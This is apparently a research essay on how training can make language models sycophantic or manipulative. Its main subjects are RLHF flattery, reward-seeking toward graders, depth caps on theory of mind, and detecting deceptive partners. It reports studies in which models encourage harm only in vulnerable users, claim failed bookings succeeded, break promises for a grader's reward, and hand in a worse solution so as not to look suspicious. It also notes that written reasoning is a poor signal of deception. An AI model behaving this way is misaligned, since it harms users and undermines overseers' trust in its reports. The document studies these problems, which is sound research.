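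Developers usually add a step. They train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then push the language model towards replies that score highly, without letting it drift too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this increases sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For a given prompt, let *p* be the share of the original model's replies that agree, and let β measure how hard training pushes for reward. Then:

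change in the share that agrees = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over agreeing replies, *m*₀ is the same average over the other replies, and *Z* is the average over all replies. The formula has no term for the user's beliefs. When a model almost never agrees with false claims, the factor *p* × (1 − *p*) is small, so training has little agreement to amplify.

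Because the weighting is exponential, training can increase flattery even when agreeing replies score worse on average, so a developer who compared only the average scores could wrongly expect flattery to fall. Suppose corrections always score 0.6, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0.5 and the tenth scores 1, for an average of 0.55. If *p* is 10%, gentle training with β = 1 lowers the share of replies that agree to 9.7%, but hard training with β = 10 raises it to 39%, because it gives far more weight to the few replies that score 1.

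### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this kind of steering in a language model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that was already safety-trained. Other language models played its users and rated its replies. After each batch of conversations, they trained Llama towards the best-rated sixteenth and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

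Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage users who wanted approval for drinking, theft or violence. It learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed, a failure users couldn't see. It also agreed with extreme political views and left out the drawbacks of risky choices that users were considering.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then changed the users in the therapy conversations so that most rated sensibly and as few as 2% would reward harmful encouragement. Profiles described this small group as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent. The model learned to give the vulnerable users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice.

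Some invented ratings show why so small a group can be enough.

| User | Rating for honest advice | Rating for encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 5 | 9 |
| Other | 8 | 2 |

If the model can't tell the users apart, encouragement raises its average rating only when more than 60% of them are vulnerable. If it can, encouraging the vulnerable users raises the average however rare they are. When they make up 2% of users, the average rises only from 7.94 to 8.02, although the harm to them may be severe. Population-wide tests can easily miss behaviour that affects so few users. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

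However, the cue has to be very strong. With these ratings, encouragement raises the expected rating only if a user who shows the cue is more than 60% likely to be vulnerable. When 2% of users are vulnerable, the cue must be about 74 times as common among them as among the others. A profile describing someone as gullible easily meets this standard, but real messages may not. In another version, the two groups were equally large and began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by the conversation that followed. It behaved harmfully with 75% of the vulnerable users and 20% of the others. Cues that weak would probably not let the model target a 2% minority precisely.

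The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. The therapy model remained harmful even when up to three-quarters of the training data came from safety datasets, though it did better on the standard tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by questioning the weather at the destination.

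Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in finished models. Flattering feedback was among the three most common strategies in their 13,000 conversations, and outright denial of facts never appeared. They suggest that training punishes blatant manipulation and leaves subtler kinds in place, though they did not test this.

### What real ratings reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the rewards used in training. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. Before the release, users in a small trial had liked the model, but some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off.

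OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account adds that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The episode fits the one-number learner well, but OpenAI made several changes at once, so we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions earned a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words in ways that didn't reflect their values, and many of these users said they regretted it. People apparently give lower ratings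 when they notice harm, but someone who has come to believe something false usually hasn't noticed.

These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Picking the reply it scored highest, out of up to 32, barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. Raw approval therefore seems to be a worse guide than a more carefully built reward model, although that model didn't discourage the behaviour either.

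The bias towards agreement in ordinary training data looks fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analysed three datasets in which people chose between replies. The chosen reply was more agreeable than the alternative more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. This gap was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement. For false claims about moral or personal matters, it ranged from +23.4 points among visitors to a public website that compares chatbots to −2.3 among annotators recruited across five countries to capture diverse values. Developers can therefore change how much their data rewards flattery by changing whom they ask and how.

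Approval can also come from a machine. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and when values were picked at random, inappropriate agreement rose in some cases and fell in others.

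This later work supports the basic mechanism but suggests that the tendency to flatter is weaker and more variable than in the simulations. None of these studies tested whether a model trained on real people's ratings learns to single out a few vulnerable users.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also learn that some process, the grader, is scoring its outputs, and work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model aiming for a high score behaves the same as one aiming to do what the developers intend.

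Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs to test whether it followed its grader's preferences or those of OpenAI's leadership. They trained two copies of the model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code for tasks that didn't mention the preferences. If each copy used the style that its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preference.

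They applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little over training.

In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise after reading that the grader and the leadership wanted opposite things.

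| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. The result held in a second test, about falsifying reports. The rise in siding with the grader was less clear in two of the four main coding tests, and these checkpoints differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. But the method also detected a stronger tendency to side with the grader in models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. In one of them, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

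To behave like this, a model has to represent what the grader rewards, but not what the grader believes about the model. It can break the promise just because it expects finished tasks to score well, without considering whether the grader thinks it kept its word. In coding, the grader is often a program that runs tests, so it has no beliefs. Predicting what the grader will reward takes only one step of reasoning, like predicting that a user will accept a confident answer.

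The grader's beliefs start to matter when the score depends on how the grader thinks the model got its answer. Højmark and colleagues cite a case reported by Anthropic in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That reasoning involves a second-order belief because it is about what a checker would believe about the model.

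### Whether knowing the individual user helps

The one-number learner treats everyone alike, while a modern assistant may remember a user's job, worries and past conversations. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues had 1,035 people discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as making the person more dependent on it) or beneficial. In half of the conditions, the model received a profile of the person's background, personality and values, with instructions to use it.

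Harmful aims doubled the odds that someone's belief moved in the harmful direction. The profiles made the conversations more personal. Human raters scored personalised conversations with a hidden aim at 3.8 out of 5 for personalisation, compared with 2.0 for the generic ones. But the profiles hardly helped other models predict how far each person's belief would move. When GPT-4o read the conversation, its predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.460, and adding the profile lowered this to 0.453. DeepSeek-V3.1's correlation improved the most, from 0.384 to 0.424.

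A model that can't use a profile to predict someone's reaction will probably struggle to tailor its message to her, although predicting a change of belief is not the same as causing one. Other experiments also suggest that personalisation plays a modest role. Shen and colleagues describe a 2024 study of political messages by Hackenburg and Margetts, in which tailoring brought mixed gains over generic messages that were already persuasive. They also cite a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues in which models with a little demographic data were much more persuasive than people in debates, though this comparison alone doesn't show how much the data contributed. In Moore and colleagues' persuasion game, o3 did well against human targets while asking them almost nothing.

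Personal details can still change an AI's answers. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. Earlier conversation with a different person also raised inappropriate agreement, so part of the effect doesn't depend on information about the user.

Information about the user may therefore matter less for working out how to persuade her than for predicting whether she will reward flattery. In the therapy simulations, the model only had to identify the vulnerable users who would reward encouragement, without tailoring an argument to them.

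### Habit or hidden model

One objection is that a policy that flatters exactly the users who reward flattery must contain an implicit model of them. In a weak sense, even the one-number learner has such a model, since its final setting reflects the fact that people reward agreement. But that number only sets how often the learner agrees. A model in any stronger sense would also let the system work out what to do when something about the user changes.

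In one version of the experiment, Williams and colleagues removed the character descriptions, so the users' profiles differed only in favourite colour. Vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when their profiles called them gullible. Liking red is unrelated to a person's judgement, so the simple rule "encourage people who like red" would explain the result. But the model might instead have learned that such people want encouragement and acted on that.

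The trained models' written reasoning is a poor guide to why they acted, because they almost always justified their harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes by misreading her profile.

The method that Højmark and colleagues used on graders could help test whether a model has learned what users want or only a rule about whom to flatter. Researchers could take a model that flatters users who like red and, without any new ratings, train one copy on invented documents in which such people have come to resent flattery and another on documents in which they still enjoy it. Both copies would go on flattering these users if the original had learned only a rule about red, but they would behave differently from each other if it had a model of what the users want.

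A further test is needed to show whether an assistant models users' beliefs about it. Suppose two users reward agreement equally often. The first takes it as a sign that the assistant knows its subject, while the second enjoys hearing that she is right. Both then learn that the assistant got its last three dates wrong. Agreement should now impress the first user less, but the second should enjoy it as much as before. An assistant that models what each user believes about it would agree less often with the first user, but not the second, before it received any new ratings.

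Researchers could also look inside the model. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signals in Claude Fable 5 that distinguish training tasks that are easy to cheat on from those that aren't. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. A similar experiment could alter the model's representation of a user's trust and check whether it flatters her less. Finding such a representation would prove little alone, because a language model represents many things about its users that may not affect whether it flatters them.

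A pure habit is less plausible in a language model than in the one-number learner, because the language model has already learned a lot about people from its training text. The o3 results also suggest that longer training can turn behaviour that happened to earn reward into behaviour that tracks what the grader rewards. If training on users' ratings works the same way, a habit of flattery could develop into a model of what each user likes to hear, one that still doesn't represent what the user believes about the AI.

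## Limiting how deeply an AI reasons about people

Training can reward flattery, and sharing a user's goals doesn't guarantee honesty. A developer might therefore try to limit what an AI can work out about its users, instead of trying to perfect its objective. A depth cap is a deliberate limit on how many nested steps an AI may reason about people. The argument for one has four premises:

1. An AI can mislead a user only if it represents her model of the AI.
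2. Developers can limit an AI's depth of reasoning and check that the limit holds.
3. An AI with a low enough limit won't out-reason its users.
4. Such an AI is still useful.

If all four hold, a depth cap prevents manipulation and is worth its drawbacks. It is appealing largely because it would work whatever the AI's objective. The AI might still score higher by misleading people, but it would be unable to plan how to do so.

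Reasoning more deeply about others does seem to give an advantage. Street and colleagues cite research in which the ringleaders among bullies had higher orders of theory of mind than their victims, and simulations in which agents with higher orders beat their opponents or negotiated better deals. Zhang and Sarkar argue that because people can reason only to a limited depth, developers need to measure and adjust the strategic depth of language models to stop the models from exploiting people. A defender of the cap could argue that it would be worthwhile if it stopped an AI from planning around what its users believe about it, even if it didn't prevent every false statement.

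### Misleading without modelling beliefs

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) lists manipulation and deception among the harmful capabilities that require theory of mind. In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Street (2024) cites studies suggesting that people deceive by foreseeing and influencing what others will think. This seems right for planned deception between people.

But an AI can also learn to mislead from reward alone, as the learner with a single number did. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a simulation in which small neural networks recommended articles to ten types of user and earned a point for each click. Users who clicked came back more often, and all users grew more interested in the topics they saw. The program periodically replaced the worst networks with copies of the best.

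The networks gradually attracted predictable users and made their tastes more predictable. Tastes drifted less when the copying ignored clicks that came from changed tastes, so reward accounted for part of the drift. These networks influenced what users liked rather than what they thought of the recommender, but reward could shape a user's trust in the same way.

A defender of the cap can still argue, more narrowly, that an AI needs a model of the user's beliefs to adapt its deception without new feedback. If so, the cap might leave the AI able to steer users only slowly and crudely, and developers could hope to catch that in tests.

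That would help, but an assistant can stay under a cap without being so crude. A model of her habits is enough for it to plan when to sound sure. Tests can also miss even steering that a model has learned, as they did when a model trained on simulated ratings gave harmful encouragement to only 2% of its users.

### Setting a limit and checking it

It can be hard to tell from an AI's behaviour whether a cap is working, because different depths often produce the same behaviour. In the bargaining game, for example, a level-2 player makes the same demand as a level-0 player.

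*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* shows how an automatic estimate of a partner's order of theory of mind can be ambiguous. Its agent simulates partners at orders zero, one and two, and checks which best predicts the real partner's moves. In a cooking game with a program that had learned by trial and error, one version of the estimate put 55% of its weight on order zero, 9% on order one and 36% on order two. The paper concludes that the program had no real theory of mind, since orders zero and two sometimes lead to the same move. An inspector who saw only the 36% might have wrongly concluded that the program had broken a cap of one.

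The AI's written reasoning might reveal more, and in Zhang and Sarkar's games the models' reasoning closely matched their moves. But those models had no reason to hide how far they reasoned. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave language models dilemmas in which honesty meant giving something up, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's analysis when telling the truth would mean losing a pay rise. Another model then read one model's reasoning, cut off before it revealed the decision, and predicted what that model would recommend. It was right about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honesty, but only about 53% of the time when it was deception, no better than chance. This experiment didn't measure nested reasoning, but it suggests that written reasoning is less informative in the deceptive cases that an inspector most needs to catch.

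Setting the limit is also hard. Current models can follow a chain of up to ten steps when prompted to, so the limit would have to hold against such prompts. It would also have to cover the software around the model, because an ordinary program can work out fourth- and fifth-order beliefs from a model's simple notes on who saw what.

A developer could try to remove the ability from the network itself. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters of small open models that mattered most for theory-of-mind questions. They excluded those that also mattered for language in general and replaced the rest with average values. Changing fewer than two parameters in 100,000 lowered one Llama model's average score from 64.9% to 47.9%, while random changes had no such effect.

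Most of the altered models also did worse on a general knowledge test and at repeating a text word for word. In a second Llama model, the change raised accuracy on one kind of question about false beliefs from 87.5% to 96.0%, but lowered it on control questions, such as those about a character who knows the truth, from 89.5% to 66.5%. The method therefore seems to damage reading in general rather than switch off a separate ability to model minds. Jamba, a model with a different design, showed no loss. None of the questions involved beliefs about beliefs, so the experiment can't show whether a developer could remove the deeper steps and keep the shallower ones.

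The best reply is to put the cap in the surrounding program. The adaptive agent in the cooking game has a separate module that predicts its partner by simulating an agent one order lower. That agent may in turn simulate another one below it. A developer could forbid these extra simulations, and an inspector could confirm the limit by reading the code. This would cap the simulations the program runs, but a language model carries out each one, and the code can't stop that model from reasoning further within a single answer.

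### How low the cap would have to sit

The assistant in the earlier example earns a point for every unchecked answer. Suppose looking things up also takes effort for it. A user at depth 0 accepts every answer, one at depth 1 checks only the hedged answers, and one at depth 2 distrusts the assistant's tone and checks many of its confident answers too.

For each depth, the table shows the new ways the assistant could plan to mislead her. A deeper assistant can also do everything a shallower one can. The last column gives a useful behaviour that a cap at that depth would remove. A lower cap also removes everything further down the column.

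| AI's depth | User at depth 0 | User at depth 1 | User at depth 2 | Useful behaviour lost if the cap is here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: represents nothing about her | none | none | none | flagging claims that she tends not to check |
| 1: her habits | guessing instead of looking things up | sounding sure about guesses | exploiting gaps in what she checks | correcting her mistaken beliefs about the AI |
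| 2: her beliefs about the AI | nothing new | a staged apology that restores her trust after an error | nothing new | recognising that she is trying to teach or correct it |
| 3: her beliefs about the AI's beliefs about her | nothing new | nothing new | needless hedges that make it look candid | none of these |

Most of the opportunities to manipulate appear as soon as the AI models people's habits. Only capping the depth of reasoning at 0 removes them all, and even then the assistant could still learn from reward to sound sure, without any planning.

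Limiting the AI to the user's own depth of reasoning would not be enough to stop it from exploiting her. An AI that learns her habits from data can exploit any that stay the same, even one that took her two steps of thought to adopt. If she checks confident answers about money but not about dates, the AI can learn this from her record and state guesses confidently only when they are about dates, without knowing why she behaves this way.

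A developer also must choose a cap without knowing who will use the product, and people differ widely in how deeply they reason. Zhang and Sarkar cite a 2024 study by Kader and Lee, which found that reasoning models reasoned about three steps deep in guessing games, while people reasoned fewer than two. Capping such a model at two steps would match it to many users but still leave it ahead of the rest.

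Lowering the cap on an AI's depth of reasoning doesn't always make it more honest. In Crawford's game with two messages, truth and lies alternate by level, so lowering the cap from two to one would turn a truthful sender into a liar. Enforcing the cap by cutting the AI's reasoning short might do further harm. Yuan and colleagues told models to deliberate for between 1 and 64 sentences, and longer deliberation generally made them more likely to recommend honesty, whereas people tend to become less honest when they have time to think. A model can spend 64 sentences weighing pros and cons without considering what anyone believes, so the length of its reasoning doesn't measure its depth. But length is much easier to limit, so developers might well limit that instead.

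Capping the depth at 1 or 2 would still protect some people. An AI that can't represent a user's suspicion can't plan to allay it by looking candid, so being suspicious still gives the user some protection. This may matter most where the stakes are high enough to make people wary. The cap does little for a user who checks only hedged answers, because the AI can mislead her at depth 1.

### What a capped AI could no longer explain

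*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, because it might otherwise topple. Someone who sees it tuck in its arm before carrying a block may think the step is pointless. She doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm, that it requires a crouch, or that tucking in the arm also makes the robot crouch.

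Chakraborti and colleagues propose comparing the robot's actual rules with what the person thinks they are, then searching for the smallest set of corrections that would make the robot's plan look best to her. Here one correction is enough, that the robot can move only with its arm tucked. The search relies on a representation of her beliefs about the robot, so a cap at depth 1 would rule it out. The same cap would prevent the card-sorting learner from telling teachers when they had probably overestimated what it had learned.

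An AI can use the same reasoning about a person's beliefs to deceive them. In the method, every correction has to agree with the robot's real rules. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) notes that an AI could instead shift the person's beliefs towards something false, such as when a personal assistant tells white lies to make its user eat healthily. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) adds that one could even call a minimal explanation a lie by omission when it relies on the person's other false beliefs. The robot's short answer does leave her ignorant about crouching. A cap that blocked the white lie would therefore also block the explanation.

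A defender could reply that an AI can explain itself without modelling anyone. For example, the robot's makers could give every user the same manual listing all its rules. This works for a robot with a dozen rules, but if an assistant explained everything about itself to everyone, a particular user would struggle to find the one fact they needed. Street points out that people usually leave out what they think their listener already knows, and that a language model could do the same to make its explanations clearer.

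The cap might still allow other useful inferences. In one of Street's examples, a user asks for help filing a tax return, which could mean that she wants to find an adviser, fill in the form or learn how filing works. To answer well, the assistant has to infer what she wants, but not what she thinks of the assistant. Much coding and mathematics requires even less inference about the user. A low cap therefore seems likely to reduce the usefulness of tutors, advisers and general assistants more than that of specialised tools. Tutors, advisers and general assistants also have the most opportunity to mislead people.

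### Adjusting the AI's depth to each user

Since no single cap suits everyone, a developer might have the AI estimate how deeply each user reasons and adjust the cap to match. The adaptive agent does this with its partners. In its simplest test, two agents choose between options A and B for 15 rounds, and each earns 5 points whenever their choices differ. They start with the same choice and remember only the last round.

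Agents at the same order never coordinated. Two first-order agents, for example, each expected the other to switch after a failure, so neither switched and both scored nothing. Agents one order apart always scored the full 75 points. The adaptive agent scored between 70 and 75 with partners at fixed orders. Two adaptive agents scored nothing together if both always relied on their best predictor so far, but averaged 68 if they sometimes tried another. A person and an assistant who adjust to each other might also fail to coordinate.

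The agents in this test were trying to coordinate, and they "matched" when one reasoned one step further than the other. If an AI's interests conflict with its user's, reasoning one step further than she does puts it at the right depth to fool her. The agents coordinated equally well whichever of them reasoned further, so a developer could instead tell the AI to stay one step below the user. But the AI has to simulate users at several depths to estimate hers, so it keeps the ability that the limit was supposed to remove.

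Matching may also matter less in ordinary conversation, where many replies are acceptable. When the agents had three options and behaved more randomly, pairs one order apart averaged between 47 and 74 points, and other pairs averaged between 41 and 66. All these tests used Llama 3.3 70B, which is well behind the leading models of late 2026, and the partners were always programs. The tests don't show that an AI can estimate a person's depth, or that people would be safer if it did.

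### Building AI without models of people

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) go further in *Thoughts on Human Models*, suggesting that researchers put more effort into advanced AI that doesn't model human preferences or behaviour at all. Their main reason is that people have to judge what the AI produces, and an AI that models its judges can learn what looks good to them instead of what is good.

In their example, an AI designs a city's transit system, and people inspect the design before building it. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that 20% of the AI's designs are good and that inspectors approve 90% of those. If the AI knows nothing about the inspectors, they might approve only 10% of the bad designs. The chance that an approved design is good is then 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If the AI makes its bad designs persuasive enough to win approval 60% of the time, that chance falls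 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or 27%. Approval is then much weaker evidence that a design is good, even though the designs are no worse.

Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with an accurate model of people is only a small design error away from manipulating them. They say that removing the model wouldn't completely solve the problem, because developers who keep adjusting the system until its designs look right may still end up with one whose designs fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure towards deception to be weaker, because it acts only when developers revise the system and not every time the system searches for a design.

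This approach requires someone to turn each vague human wish into a precise task that doesn't refer to people, which is hard even for a transit system, since people will ride it. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them. They also say that an AI trained on human text and video is much more likely to model people than one trained in a computer-generated world. Current assistants learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so developers would have to start again to apply the approach to them. People also want to supervise these systems, and their feedback teaches a system about its supervisors. Still, the approach could suit a system that only has to find proofs, since a program can check them and nobody has to approve them.

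### Ignoring gains that come through influence

An AI could also keep its model of people but gain nothing from using it to influence them. Farquhar and colleagues propose training the AI on an objective that leaves out any gain that comes through a "delicate" part of the world. They call a part delicate if developers can't easily say what it should be like and an AI could do harm by changing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example, and a user's trust in her assistant could be another.

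One example is an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The proposed objective scores each plan as if the person stayed put whatever the agent did, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it is allowed to respond to changes it didn't set out to cause.

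This removes the term for gains made through the user's belief from the earlier formula for an AI's payoff, and keeps the direct effect. Suppose developers scored the plate-carrying robot this way, as if its partner's opinion of it never changed. The scoring would then assume that she does the same on the second trip whatever the robot does on the first, so the robot would bring the load that scored highest on the first trip, which is two plates. This would remove the trick without limiting how well the robot understands her.

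The objective removes the incentive to influence the delicate part, but the AI may still change it as a side effect. In the article simulation, the objective slowed the drift in tastes with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. But tastes still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were completely random. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning it rarely comes to harm unless someone tries to change it. A user's trust may not be that stable, since an assistant that habitually sounds sure can mislead her even when it has nothing to gain.

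Developers also have to estimate what the user would have believed if the AI had acted differently. Experiments can't settle this over several steps, so developers need a simulation or a simple assumption, for example that the user's beliefs stay the same. Farquhar and colleagues tried the objective only on the ice-cream problem and the article simulation, neither of which involved a language model.

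The objective also removes good reasons to influence people. Carey and Everitt point out that an AI trained this way has no incentive to inform the human properly. The card-sorting learner's comments helped only by changing what the teacher believed about it, so under this objective the learner would have no reason to make them. A developer could partly make up for this by scoring an assistant's statements about itself against the facts, for instance by checking whether 90% of the answers it calls 90% certain are right. The assistant would then have a reason to report its confidence honestly, whatever the effect on the user's trust. But it would still gain nothing by noticing that a particular user had misunderstood the report.

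## How a user who reasons less deeply can still resist

Developers can limit how an AI reasons about people, or stop it from gaining by influencing them, but neither method protects users completely. So some of the protection has to come from the user, even if the AI reasons more deeply than she does.

### Why a shallower player can't model a deeper one

In strict models of nested reasoning, each player considers only partners who reason less deeply than it does. On the scale that starts at −1, a player at depth 0 imagines partners who have no model of it. A partner at depth 1 does model the depth-0 player, and predicts what that player will conclude from each move. To represent this partner, the depth-0 player would have to represent its own reasoning as the partner sees it, which would put it at depth 2. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) trace the limit to the paradox of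 self-reference this would create.

More evidence doesn't help a player whose starting hypotheses leave out the truth, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among those hypotheses. The player settles on a false hypothesis that fits the evidence, and a partner who reasons more deeply can choose which one.

People are less rigid than these models. A user can suspect that an assistant is manipulating her without working out how, and many people reason a step further once they have watched an opponent for a while. But deeper reasoning takes much more computation. According to *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023), an agent at depth *k* that considers *M* kinds of partner has to solve *M*^*k* planning problems. With ten kinds of partner, that means ten problems at depth 1 and a thousand at depth 3.

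### A sender who poses as random

Alon, Barnby and colleagues simulated this disadvantage in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing for that round.

The receiver is at depth 0 and knows of two kinds of sender. A random sender picks each offer at random from the eleven possible shares and ignores the replies. A threshold sender wants to keep at least a set amount, either 0.1 or 0.5. It opens with an offer close to zero, then offers more after a refusal and less after an acceptance.

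The first offer usually shows the receiver which kind of sender it faces. The receiver refuses a threshold sender's low offers until they improve, but accepts every offer from a random sender because refusing would only lose money.

A sender at depth 1 can predict this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is choosing at random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them.

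The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly. A random sender is equally likely to produce any particular series of offers, so a long run of low ones doesn't count against the sender being random. The deceptive sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when its own threshold was 0.1, and 70% more when it was 0.5.

A user who thinks an assistant's wrong answers are due to chance sees no point in objecting to them, so an assistant that gained from certain errors would benefit from making them look random.

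### Noticing that nothing fits

The receiver can't model the deceptive sender, but it can notice that the sender doesn't behave like any type of sender it knows. Alon and colleagues compare this to ants guarding a nest against a parasite that looks like an ant. The guards don't need to know what a parasite is to notice that one of the ants is eating instead of working.

Their defence runs two checks on each kind of sender that the receiver knows. The first tests whether the offers are typical of that kind. The receiver simulates 200 series of offers and compresses each with gzip, a common file-compression program that shrinks repetitive series more than jumbled ones. It then compares the results with the compressed size of the real series.

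This check detects a pattern that Bayes' rule missed. A random sender is equally likely to produce any of about 3.1 trillion series of twelve offers, but only eleven of those repeat the same offer throughout. Repeatedly offering 0.1 is therefore very untypical of a random sender, even though every other particular series was just as unlikely.

The second check compares the receiver's total earnings with its simulated earnings from each kind of sender. The receiver permanently rules out any kind that fails either check. Once no kinds are left, it refuses every further offer, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger, and both sides earn nothing for the rest of the game.

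The right fallback depends on the game. Alon and colleagues also tested a game in which one player's gain was the other's loss, so no move could punish both. A player at depth 1 tried to bluff, and a player at depth 2 saw through the bluff and won 2 points a round. With the defence, the depth-1 player noticed that its opponent was behaving oddly and switched to the move whose worst possible result was least bad. That happened to be the honest move, and both players then scored zero.

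### Why the threat changes the sender's behaviour

The deceptive sender can simulate the receiver's checks as well as its beliefs, so it can predict when the refusals will start. Suppose that offering 0.1 every round would set off the alarm after four rounds. The sender would keep 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 units. If varied offers averaging 0.3 avoided the alarm for all twelve rounds, it would keep 12 × 0.7 = 8.4 units. The sender therefore does better by offering more, and the receiver may never have to refuse an offer.

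The threat works only if the receiver is committed to carrying it out. After a run of bad offers, a receiver that reconsidered would accept 0.1, because 0.1 is better than nothing. A sender that expected this would ignore the threat. The receiver's predictability, which made it easy to exploit, also makes its threat believable.

In the simulations, the deceptive senders still posed as random, but they varied their offers more and could no longer make only low ones. The ratio of the sender's income to the receiver's fell in both settings that Alon and colleagues illustrate, by more than 40% in one of them. The threat didn't deter senders completely. The sender with the lower threshold evaded the checks for as long as that was profitable, then set off the alarm. With a stricter first check, it set off the alarm after six rounds.

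The sender with the higher threshold had less room to adapt. A random sender offers half on average, so imitating one faithfully gains nothing for a sender that wants to keep at least half. At most settings, the higher-threshold sender set off the alarm quickly.

A narrower gap doesn't mean that the receiver earns more. The table shows its approximate average income per round.

| Partner | No defence | Defence at its best settings | Defence at its worst settings |
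|---|---|---|---|
| Random sender | 0.5 | 0.4 | lower still |
| Deceiver with threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | less than 0.05 |
| Deceiver with threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | slightly above 0.1 | below 0.1 |

Even a well-tuned defence lowers the receiver's payoff by about 0.1 per round against a harmless partner, and raises it by about 0.1 against the less greedy deceiver. If one setting produced both results, the defence would help overall only when deceivers outnumbered harmless partners. Someone whose partners are mostly honest would be worse off using it, unless the threat of it also kept deceivers away.

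### False alarms and paranoia

The defence loses money against random senders because it often mistakes them for deceivers. At the loosest setting, the chance of a false alarm during the game stayed below one half, and at the strictest settings it was close to one. Each false alarm does a lot of damage because the grim trigger ends the relationship after just one. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, and note that players who can talk could give a warning first.

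They also propose over-sensitive detection as an explanation of paranoia. Someone who tolerates very little deviation will keep finding that people don't behave as she expects, and may conclude that they mean her harm even without an elaborate theory of their motives.

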